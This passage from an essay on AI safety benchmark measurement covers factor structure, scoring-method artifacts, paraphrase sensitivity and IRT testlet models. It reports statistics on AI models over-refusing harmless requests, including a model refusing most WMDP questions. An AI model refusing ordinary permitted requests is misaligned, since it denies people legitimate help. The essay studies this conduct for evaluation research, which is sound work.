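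One factor explained 47% of the variance in θ, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution fitted badly. Its RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between the real correlations and the ones the factors predict, was 0.32. A close fit is below 0.06, and no solution reached that. The CFI, which measures how much better the factors fit the data than a model in which all the benchmarks are unrelated, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The usual minimum is 0.95. However, a three-factor solution has 21 free parameters to fit 28 correlations, so a high CFI is easy to reach.

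As a check, they fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the items and predicted the responses of language models left out of the fit. Dividing their published log-likelihoods by the number of responses gives a log-loss of 0.416 with one dimension, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. BIC was best with two. They conclude firmly that there are "at least two" dimensions but acknowledge that they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

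| Factor | Benchmark | Stated purpose | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Harm refusal | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text similarity |
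| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank models almost identically. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. A model passes an OR-Bench-Hard item by answering a harmless request that looks harmful, so these benchmarks seem to lie along one line that runs from models that refuse a lot to models that refuse little. (The study kept 296 HarmBench items, close to the 300 that don't concern copyright, so the copyright items that stand apart within HarmBench were probably not included.)

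The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Contextual harm is closer to it, at 0.65.

The benchmarks don't separate into three groups as cleanly as the table suggests. AHB, which tests whether refusals hold up when a harmful request changes style, correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. If each benchmark loaded only on its own factor, that correlation would be near zero, because the two factors are uncorrelated. So either at least one of the two benchmarks also loads on another factor, or the three factors leave a large correlation unexplained.

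### Two factors with two benchmarks each

The truthfulness factor depends mainly on one correlation, 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and the contextual harm factor on another, 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. A factor explains such a correlation as the product of the two benchmarks' loadings. Loadings of 0.76 and 0.76 give 0.58, but so do 0.60 and 0.97. The correlations with the other six benchmarks help narrow down the loadings, but anything two benchmarks have in common can produce a factor of this kind, whether or not it is related to safety.

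The factor names don't show what that common element is. Do-Not-Answer consists of risky requests that a model should decline, and the paper lists it as a test of harm refusal, yet it is one of the two benchmarks in the truthfulness factor. AdvBench is also a harm-refusal benchmark, and nothing in its description suggests that context matters more there than in HarmBench, which has a hundred items that include a background passage.

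Health-ORSC is the most puzzling case. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *Health-ORSC-Bench* by rewriting harmful health requests into harmless ones that resemble them, and kept a prompt only if at least four of seven moderation models considered it harmless. The benchmark counts a refusal as an error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 Health-ORSC items without specifying which ones, or whether a pass means an answer or a refusal. If a pass means refusing a harmless prompt, a high score shows over-refusal. If it means answering one, it is hard to see why models that pass more of these items also refuse more AdvBench prompts. The 200 items could instead come from the harmful originals, in which case they test ordinary refusal of harmful requests in one domain.

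Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loading patterns. In a post about the paper, they write that they "eyeballed" those patterns and that the names need more validation.

### Shared-method variance

Scoring methods, listed in the last column of the table, might also explain the factors. The first group uses only language-model judges, the third uses only string matching, and the second uses a trained classifier and a text-similarity measure. A random split of the benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the scoring methods this well only once in 210 times. That figure overstates the coincidence, because nobody would have put the classifier and the text-similarity measure in one category before seeing the factors. The match is still close enough to need an explanation.

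Psychologists call the underlying problem *shared-method variance*. Two questionnaires can correlate because they measure the same trait, or because people who tend to agree with statements, whatever their content, do so on both. In the equation above, the errors e are supposed to be unrelated across tests. A shared method breaks that assumption because it pushes a test-taker's scores in the same direction on every test that uses it.

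If the trait accounts for 30% of the variance in each test, the method for 50% and noise for 20%, and all traits and methods are uncorrelated, then two tests of the same trait by different methods would correlate at 0.30, while two tests of different traits by the same method would correlate at 0.50. A factor analysis of such tests would produce factors that correspond to methods, and an analyst who didn't check would label them as traits.

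In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure every trait by every method and compare the correlations. Tests of the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ, and more strongly than tests of different traits that share a method. The eight benchmarks don't allow this comparison because each has only one scoring method.

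String matching could plausibly create a factor because it looks for stock refusal phrases. A model that declines in other words counts as complying, and one that apologises and then helps counts as refusing, so a model's phrasing habits would shift its scores on AdvBench and Health-ORSC together. The original Health-ORSC results suggest how large these errors can be. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, string matching counted 0.1% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max as refusals. But when Zhang, Huang and colleagues had a language model grade the answers, only about 70% answered the question even partially. Many of the rest may have been refusals or general safety advice that string matching missed.

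The same explanation is weaker for truthfulness, because a classifier and a similarity measure have little in common as methods. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models twice, the classifier's verdicts changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items, while the similarity measure's changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items. The explanation also can't fully account for the refusal benchmarks. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65 even though one is scored by language-model judges and the other by string matching, so a good part of what these benchmarks measure doesn't depend on the scoring method.

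None of the paper's appendices tests for shared-method variance. They compare different numbers of factors, extraction methods and IRT models. According to one appendix, lenient judging might set a minimum pass rate for some HarmBench items, but this concerns the shape of the IRT curve within one benchmark. Fitting the items directly doesn't help either, because all the items in a benchmark share the same judge.

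### A wider comparison of concepts and formats

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published a month later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of scoring methods directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or whose rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format.

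Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed more closely than safety benchmarks with the same label, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, some pairs produced unrelated or even reversed rankings. A label like "bias" may cover several different properties, so Desai and colleagues are right not to conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

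A regression over every pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks predicted the correlation between the two from whether they had the same concept and whether they had the same answer format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a language-model judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats (language-model judge and everything else), the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

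The design can't separate the effects of judge and content very well, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that judges matter more. All the refusal benchmarks in the comparison use a language-model judge except the multiple-choice part of SGBench, and none of the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do. The pairs of benchmarks that share a judge are therefore almost the same as the pairs that both test refusal. The only remaining evidence for separating the two effects is that one exception and the correlation between reasoning and comprehension tests, which general ability would explain regardless of how the tests are scored.

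A second comparison comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different groups than between scores for the same group from different benchmarks. A benchmark's design can apparently affect its scores more than the property it is named for. But the design includes the task and wording as well as the scoring, so this result doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

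Desai and colleagues also regraded four of the refusal and over-refusal benchmarks with a second language model, and none of their main results changed by more than 0.06. This suggests that the choice between those two judges matters little. But the check didn't compare language-model grading with string matching, which is the comparison that matters for the three factors.

### What rescoring would settle

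The direct test is to regrade the models' existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers with the kind of language-model judge that the first group uses, then repeat the factor analysis. For 134 models and 720 items, that means grading about 96,000 answers, with no new queries to the models under test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their response data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a database entry covering 26 models, already makes such regrading possible. It scores answers by refusal phrases but keeps the full text so that others can grade it with a language model.

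If AdvBench then correlated with HarmBench about as well as SORRY-Bench does, the contextual-harm factor would mostly be a product of string matching. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still grouped together, separately from HarmBench, the factor would need an explanation based on the prompts. String matching and the prompts could both contribute, since the two groups of benchmarks also differ in how hard their requests are and when researchers wrote them.

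Regrading every answer with one language model would not be enough, because that judge's mistakes would affect all eight benchmarks. It would be better to grade every answer with at least two methods, which would mean also using string matching on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The analyst could then compare the same benchmark under different judges with different benchmarks under the same judge, as Campbell and Fiske intended. Refusal phrases aren't a sensible measure of truthfulness, so TruthfulQA would be awkward to include, and the second factor would probably need a different test.

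### Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

The negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard raise the question of whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Four studies found very different results. The table uses the same sign convention for all of them, so a positive correlation always means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

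Its first row comes from *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. The last row comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models as controllers of a robot that looks after patients.

| Study | Models | Correlation between the two kinds of refusal |
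|---|---|---|
| *OR-Bench* | 32 | 0.88 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 0.42 |
| *Robotic Health Attendant Control* | 72 | 0.10 |

Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of harmless prompts. OR-Bench created its harmless prompts by rewriting harmful requests, so a cautious model may well refuse them. The robot study paired its harmful instructions with benign ones that models mostly carried out. The average over-refusal rate was only 11.9%, and 44 of the 72 models were below 10%. With so little variation, a real connection between safety and over-refusal would be hard to see. The robot study concludes that safety and compliance with harmless instructions are largely independent, which may be true of the instructions it used but doesn't carry over to borderline ones.

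The 0.42 is an average over many pairs of benchmarks, including pairs with the multiple-choice part of SGBench. That part tends to rank models as other multiple-choice tests do, so it may pull the average towards zero. Desai and colleagues also found that the correlation was 0.51 among models released before October 2024 and 0.30 among later ones. Developers may have become better at training models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless lookalikes, although each group has fewer than 30 models, many of them related.

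Even the strongest of these correlations allows exceptions. A correlation of 0.7 means the two scores share about half their variance, so a model's HarmBench score is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse harmless requests. Judges can also inflate the correlation. If a judge tends to count one model's cautious style as refusal, that model will appear safer on harmful requests and more over-cautious on harmless ones, even if it is willing to do the same things as other models.

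In an item-level analysis, Desai and colleagues compared two Rasch models for each pair of benchmarks, one that gives each language model a single θ and one that gives it two. The second θ improved predictions by 0.062 in AUC for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, more than for any other pairing of concepts. In a Rasch model, the chance of a pass must rise with θ on every item. If refusal strictness raises one score and lowers the other, one θ cannot fit both, even if strictness is a single trait. Before fitting, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for two other concepts that ran opposite to capability, but they report no such step for over-refusal. The 0.062 gain may therefore largely reflect the opposite direction of the scoring, and it need not contradict the idea of a single line from lax to strict.

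### What changes when the suite includes reasoning tests

All eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' suite are safety benchmarks. If general ability affects some of the scores, the analysis cannot identify that effect and may label it as a different factor. TruthfulQA is a likely case, because Desai and colleagues class it as a test of knowledge and found that benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rank models in nearly the same way. The "truthfulness" factor may therefore partly measure how capable a model is. Adding a few ordinary reasoning benchmarks to the suite would show whether TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer still form a separate factor.

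*BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analyzed 100 open-weight models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in all. Its multidimensional item response theory (IRT) model had no information about the purpose of any benchmark, yet it recovered two main dimensions. Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety after the benchmarks that correlated with each.

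| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Correlation with reasoning dimension | Correlation with safety dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| WildGuardTest | Safety | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

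The direction of a dimension is arbitrary. An item's discrimination always multiplies the trait, and (−a)(−θ) = aθ, so reversing the sign of every model's safety trait and of every item's discrimination on it leaves all the predictions unchanged. In this fit, the safe end of the dimension happened to get the negative numbers, so HarmBench's −0.90 in the last column means that its scores follow the safety dimension closely, not that safer models do worse on it. A benchmark's sign is informative only when compared with the signs of other benchmarks on the same dimension.

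BBQ is meant to test social bias, but its scores correlate with reasoning ability and almost not at all with the safety dimension. Its questions describe people from different groups and ask something that a stereotype might seem to answer. In the ambiguous questions, the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. Desai and colleagues point out that a model can get these wrong because of the stereotype or because it reasons badly. They tested BBQ's accuracy score with other models and a different method, and it again correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Because the two studies agree, this is one of the firmer results about any single benchmark. It matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in their sample reported in the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases.

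WMDP is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models score as safer when they answer fewer questions correctly, so more capable models score as less safe. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, which the scoring counted as wrong answers. A strong model that refuses can therefore score about the same as a weak model that doesn't know the answers and guesses.

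XSTest correlates with both the safety and reasoning dimensions, which fits its design, since about half its prompts are unsafe and half are safe but look unsafe. Ai2 found the same division within WildJailbreak, where the harmful prompts correlate with safety and the harmless ones lean towards reasoning. This differs from the view that OR-Bench-Hard simply measures refusal strictness in reverse. Recognising that a suspicious-looking request is harmless may take some reasoning, and Ai2's suite has a dimension that can capture this. Testing whether reasoning explains the difference would require both kinds of over-refusal prompt in one suite.

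HarmBench's copyright items were much less aligned with safety than its other items. This is consistent with the analysis of HarmBench alone, where the copyright items also separated from the rest.

The two dimensions depend heavily on Ai2's choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. An analysis of six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks is likely to find one dimension for reasoning and one for safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions each time, so the estimates are stable for these models and questions, but another suite might not yield them. The strong safety dimension also doesn't show that all refusals of harmful requests have a single source, because the analysis could easily miss a division among kinds of harm that is smaller than the difference between safety and reasoning.

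In Ai2's prediction test, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. This doesn't help determine the number of dimensions, because the simpler method ignores differences in difficulty between questions. An IRT model with one dimension would also account for difficulty, and it's unclear how much of the nine-point gain it would achieve. For ranking models on hidden questions, a plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and have open weights, so the correlations may be different for today's models and for closed ones.

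### Why reproducing a ranking isn't enough

Spagliardi and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.97 between θ and pass rates on each of six benchmarks, but this is not evidence of a single trait.

Because the 2PL weights each pass by the item's discrimination, comparing θ with the pass rate means comparing a weighted count of passes with an unweighted one. Suppose half of a benchmark's items measure one trait and half measure another, the two traits are completely unrelated, and models vary equally on both. Let S₁ and S₂ be the numbers of passes in the two halves. If items in the first half have weights 1.5 times as large as those in the second, the correlation between 1.5S₁ + S₂ and S₁ + S₂ is

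(1.5 + 1) / √(2 × (1.5² + 1²)) ≈ 0.98

Two unrelated traits can therefore produce the same near-perfect agreement as a single trait. The correlation falls much further only if the IRT model gives almost no weight to one half of the items.

WMDP's biology questions, one of the six benchmarks, are a real example. There too, θ closely matched the ranking by pass rate. Spagliardi and colleagues call θ "latent safety ability", but Ai2's results suggest that WMDP scores mostly reflect a lack of capability. A high θ may therefore identify models that know little biology, and the name can be wrong even when the statistical fit is excellent.

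Their other check compared the predicted and observed share of models that answer each item safely, and the typical error was no more than 0.04. But the software adjusts each item's difficulty parameter to match that item's pass rate, so the predictions would probably fit well regardless of the number of traits. The researchers describe this as a check of how well the statistical model recovers the data it was fitted to, not a test on new data.

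The accuracy of a short version of a benchmark also doesn't show that the benchmark measures a single trait. On AIR-Bench, six items chosen to suit each model were enough to rank held-out models in an order that correlated 0.91 with the full ranking. Six items can't cover most of the benchmark's 314 risk categories. They predict the ranking well because models' overall order is easy to predict, but they would miss a model's serious weakness in one category.

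Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar loss when they shortened their whole suite. Rankings from a 25-item test made for the truthfulness factor correlated at 0.73 with those from TruthfulQA. When they spread the same number of items across all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60. A short test that reproduces the overall ranking well can still lose much of the suite's information about a less common trait.

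## The same request in different words

Most safety benchmarks word each request in only one way, so a model's score may depend on that wording. SORRY-Bench, one of the refusal benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' suite, has included reworded versions of its harmful requests since 2024. Comparing wordings may be easier than comparing harm domains or languages, because both versions ask for the same thing in the same language. If a model's pass rate falls after rewording, though, the new wording could be harder for every model or only for some, or the answers could have changed by chance.

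### Why percentage gaps mislead

Suppose a new wording lowers every model's log-odds of answering a request safely by 1 (one logit). The first two rows of this table show the effect on two models. The third shows the effect on the safer model if its log-odds fell by 2 instead.

| Model | Original wording | New wording | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe | 73% | 50% | −23 | −1 |
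| Safer | 95% | 88% | −7 | −1 |
| Safer, larger shift | 95% | 73% | −22 | −2 |

The less safe model loses 23 percentage points from the same shift and the safer one only 7, because a probability near 100% moves little when the log-odds change. Unequal percentage gaps therefore don't prove differential item functioning (DIF), which can also be present when the gaps are equal. In the third row, the safer model loses about as many points as the less safe one, although the wording affects it twice as strongly. If all of one developer's models showed this stronger effect and another's didn't, the new wording would have DIF between the two developers, and an analyst who compared percentages would miss it.

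Analysts need the results for each request, because converting a benchmark's average pass rate to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. For example, a model whose log-odds of passing are 3 on half the requests and −3 on the other half passes 50% of them. Lowering all of its log-odds by 1 reduces the average only to 45%, which looks like a shift of 0.2 in log-odds.

### Flips that happen by chance

A model might answer a certain request safely 90% of the time, however the user words it. A researcher who tries five wordings once each would then have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵) of getting both safe and unsafe answers, and could easily mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording.

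*The Instability of Safety* measured how often answers change when the wording stays fixed. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), five times at each. A judge labelled every answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. Across all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the labels differed on 13% to 24% of prompts, and even at temperature 0, the least random setting, they differed on 5% to 12%. Some of this variation came from inconsistent grading, which alone accounted for at least nine of one model's 81 changes at temperature 0.

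Chance also affects answers about some kinds of harm more than others. In an exploratory analysis, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a prompt's 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. In a study that tries each wording once, models would probably appear more sensitive to wording about copyright than about self-harm, even if wording had no effect on either.

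This makes one of the larger paraphrase studies hard to interpret. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 115 dual-use requests, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, in five wordings each. On average across the 20 models tested, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For 25%, some answers were safe and others unsafe, which the researchers attribute to small changes in wording.

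Fifteen of the 20 models ran at their default temperature, with one answer per wording, so chance could explain much of that 25%. That figure is only slightly above the rates for a fixed wording at temperature 1, although the two studies used different models, labels and prompts. The other five models ran at temperature 0, so any flips in their answers are better evidence of a wording effect. Asking every model the same wording five times would have given a baseline.

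### Five wordings are not five items

Counting each paraphrase of a request as a new benchmark item breaks the assumption of local independence. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) lists asking the same question twice in slightly different language among the causes of this problem, known as local dependence.

Correlated answers can carry much less information than independent ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests in five wordings each, and answers to two wordings of the same request correlate at 0.8. The 500 answers then carry as much information about the pass rate as 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 119 independent answers. If a model passes 70% of the 500, the standard error of its pass rate is about 4.2 percentage points, but assuming independence would give 2.0.

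Answers within a set cluster strongly in OpenSafeIntent's results. Every mixed set has at least one unsafe answer among its five, so at most 73.5% of all answers were safe. If each answer had independently had that probability of being safe, only about 21% of sets would have been entirely safe, but 53% were. Some of this clustering is expected because some models are safer and some requests are easier, and item response theory (IRT) accounts for both differences. Local dependence is the agreement that remains after accounting for them.

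*Clustered bootstrapping* is enough for a simple pass rate, and *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) proposes it for estimating accuracy. The analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of requests, each with all its wordings, and measures how much the pass rate varies between samples. The resulting margin of error accounts for clustering in the answers but doesn't show why they cluster.

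A testlet model represents the clustering directly. A *testlet* is a group of items with a common source, such as several questions about one reading passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added a term to the usual IRT formula for each combination of test-taker and testlet. Their version used a normal curve, but with the logistic curve from earlier it becomes

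P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b + η))

Here η is one model's shift on one request, and it is the same for every wording of that request. A positive η means the model is stricter about the request than its θ would predict. Each wording has its own difficulty b, which is higher for wordings that are harder for every model.

For example, suppose a = 1, b = 0 and two models both have θ = 1. The one with η = 1.5 has a 92% chance of passing each wording, and the one with η = −1.5 has a 38% chance. A model picked at random from the two has a 34% chance of passing all five wordings. Treating the wordings as independent items with the same average pass rate of 65% would give 12%.

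Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* that the variance of η across models measures the dependence. If this variance is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model (2PL). On a safety benchmark, a large variance would mean that models treat a request differently for reasons other than their general tendency to refuse. For example, one developer's policy might allow the request. Averaging over more wordings of a request gives a better estimate of θ + η for that request, but only new requests can separate θ from η.

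Lu and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative, treating each testlet as a single item with several possible scores. A request with five wordings would get a score from 0 to 5. This works if the dependence is moderate and most other items are independent, but a score of 4 doesn't show which wording failed, so the method can't be used to study the wordings themselves.

### Looking for leftover correlation

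Analysts can check for local dependence with Yen's Q3, a statistic Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. They fit an IRT model without testlet terms, then subtract the predicted chance of a pass from each actual result. If a language model's predicted chance of passing an item is 73%, the residual is 0.27 for a pass and −0.73 for a failure. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across the language models tested. For a pair of paraphrases, a high Q3 means that language models tend to do unexpectedly well on both or unexpectedly badly on both.

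Many researchers flag pairs with a Q3 above 0.2, but Christensen and colleagues found published cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, with little justification. They simulated 10,000 sets of responses without local dependence for each of 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other features. No single cut-off suited every combination, because the largest Q3 arising by chance was higher with fewer test-takers or more items. Christensen and colleagues recommend simulating a cut-off for each data set and comparing each Q3 with the average Q3, which tends to be slightly negative even for independent items.

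This advice matters more for AI than for school tests because those simulations used at least 200 people, while many safety studies have fewer than 100 models. With 60 unrelated models, a correlation's standard error is about 0.13, so roughly 6% of independent item pairs would have correlations above 0.2 by chance. A benchmark of 300 items has 44,850 pairs, so this cutoff would falsely flag more than 2,500 of them.

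*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applied Q3 to five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, using 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. After subtracting the average Q3, between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs exceeded 0.2, and the paper suggests shared templates or topics as the likely reason. None of the five benchmarks tests refusal or contains deliberate sets of paraphrases. On a safety benchmark with reworded requests, it would be useful to compare Q3 for pairs from the same request with Q3 for pairs from different requests. A high Q3 within a request could mean either that the wordings are redundant or that the request also measures a second trait, and this comparison wouldn't show which.

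### ParaGuard

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied over-refusal, asking whether models accept one phrasing of a harmless request and refuse a near-equivalent. Their data set, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 prompts in three collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They generated five paraphrases of each prompt by changing words or register, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the whole prompt.

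Automatic filters kept a paraphrase if it was similar enough in meaning to the original, different enough in spelling, and in the middle range of a combined risk score. Similar enough in meaning meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. Nine models then answered 10,724 prompts at temperature 0, with the same safety instruction around each prompt. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

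For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They gave each pair a "confusion" score that combines three differences between the prompts: their word embeddings (40%), the model's next-word probabilities (10%), and their perplexity (50%), which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.

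| Model | Refusal rate | Average confusion score | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

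Anonto and colleagues emphasise that models with the same refusal rate can have very different confusion rates. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. The researchers conclude that refusal rates don't show how consistently a model refuses.

The hundredfold difference comes mostly from the cut-off. The two models' average scores are only 0.067 apart, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of just under 0.04. Mistral's average is slightly below the cut-off of 0.75, so many of its scores exceed it. Qwen's average is more than two standard deviations below the cut-off, so hardly any of its scores do. If the scores followed a normal distribution, these figures would give confusion rates of about 37% and 1%. The researchers chose both the cut-off and the weights after trying a range of values, and a different cut-off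 would give a much smaller ratio.

A more basic problem is that the confusion rate doesn't count flips. The five accepted prompts come from the whole data set, so they may not be rewordings of the refused one. All three parts of the score also increase when the model processes two prompts differently, so a high score could mean that the accepted prompts weren't very close to the refused one. The researchers did find that scores rose slightly with sentence similarity, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The published results also don't show whether Mistral 7B treats different wordings consistently. Its 499 refusals could be about 93 requests refused in every wording, or 499 requests refused in only one wording each.

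At least one of the refused prompts very likely had a rewording that the model accepted. The natural measure is the share of the 2,000 requests for which a model accepted some wordings and refused others, and anyone with the original responses could calculate it without querying the models again. Because the models ran at temperature 0, chance would explain fewer of these differences than in OpenSafeIntent.

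ParaGuard's scoring by refusal phrases could exaggerate models' sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid matching of answers has this effect, because models respond to different prompts with different but equivalent answers, which a language-model judge can recognise as equivalent.

### When the request itself has changed

A flip is a fault in the model only if both wordings deserve the same response. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) shows how a paraphrase can gradually become a different request. It used GPT-4o to rewrite phrases at three levels. The first level changes the surface wording but keeps the main objects and actions. The second drops some constraints, such as the word "legally", and the third reduces the phrase to its general aim. The first level would usually give a fair paraphrase for a safety test, but dropping "legally" would not, since a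 model has good reason to treat a question about legal methods differently from one that doesn't mention the law.

ParaGuard's filters don't reliably catch such changes. A question about preventing a theft and one about committing it share most of their topic and vocabulary, so their embeddings could easily have a similarity above 0.60. ParaGuard places 436 prompts in a group it describes as similar on the surface but with drift in meaning, and it reports no human check that the paraphrases are equivalent. OpenSafeIntent did use human raters, but it asked them about the main versions of each request, not the paraphrases.

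*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter procedure to reword a test of whether models attend first to a living subject or an object. A language model rewrote 285 questions under instructions to keep every number, option and physical detail and to add no new hazards or moral rules. Two other models independently compared each rewrite with its original. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either model rejected, which left 262. They did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which to drop. They read 50 of the remaining rewrites and found no changes in meaning, although with a sample that size, up to about 6% could still be faulty. Rewording had no statistically reliable effect on any of the four models tested.

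Human raters could follow the same procedure on a refusal benchmark, with a few additions. They should judge not only whether two wordings mean the same thing but also whether the same answer would be equally acceptable for both, because a change of tone can reasonably alter a reader's view of the user's purpose. Some raters could score the harmfulness of single wordings without seeing the pairs. Near-unanimous approval could mean either that the paraphrases are good or that the raters aren't reading closely. Mixing in pairs with a deliberate change, such as a missing "legally", would show whether the raters notice the difference.

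This check is needed even when two wordings get similar answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in its official wording and in a paraphrase. Across the 62 questions, the answers under the two wordings correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. But only one of the five models showed a robust negative shift on economic questions between Spanish and English with the official wording, compared with four with the paraphrase. A correlation doesn't change when every answer moves by the same amount, so it can be high even when the wording affects the average.

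If raters confirm that two wordings are equivalent, a reliable gap between the responses to them reflects the models' behaviour. This holds even if the gap is the same for every model, because a consistent model would treat both wordings alike. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that grammatical form alone changed refusal in 16 models, while internal recognition of harm stayed about constant in the models they examined for it. These results together suggest a real difference in behaviour.

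### A test that nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published a formal test of DIF or measurement invariance across paraphrases of safety prompts. The closest work is *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, the dissertation that treats prompt configurations as groups. It uses data from *DOVE*, in which Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied prompt features such as delimiters, answer labels and instruction wording. The data come from capability tests and cover five models, too few to compare developers. In simulations, the dissertation's method was accurate when there were enough prompt configurations, but a safety request might have only five wordings.

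A test for safety prompts could extend the testlet model. Leaving out discrimination for simplicity, the log-odds that one model passes one wording of one request would be

log-odds(pass) = θ + η − b + ζ

The first three terms are the same as in the testlet model, and ζ is the effect of this wording on the particular AI model. Differences in b between wordings of the same request show which wordings are harder for all models. If ζ is consistently lower for one developer's models than for another's, the wording has DIF between the developers. Repeated answers to each wording make it possible to distinguish ζ from chance variation.

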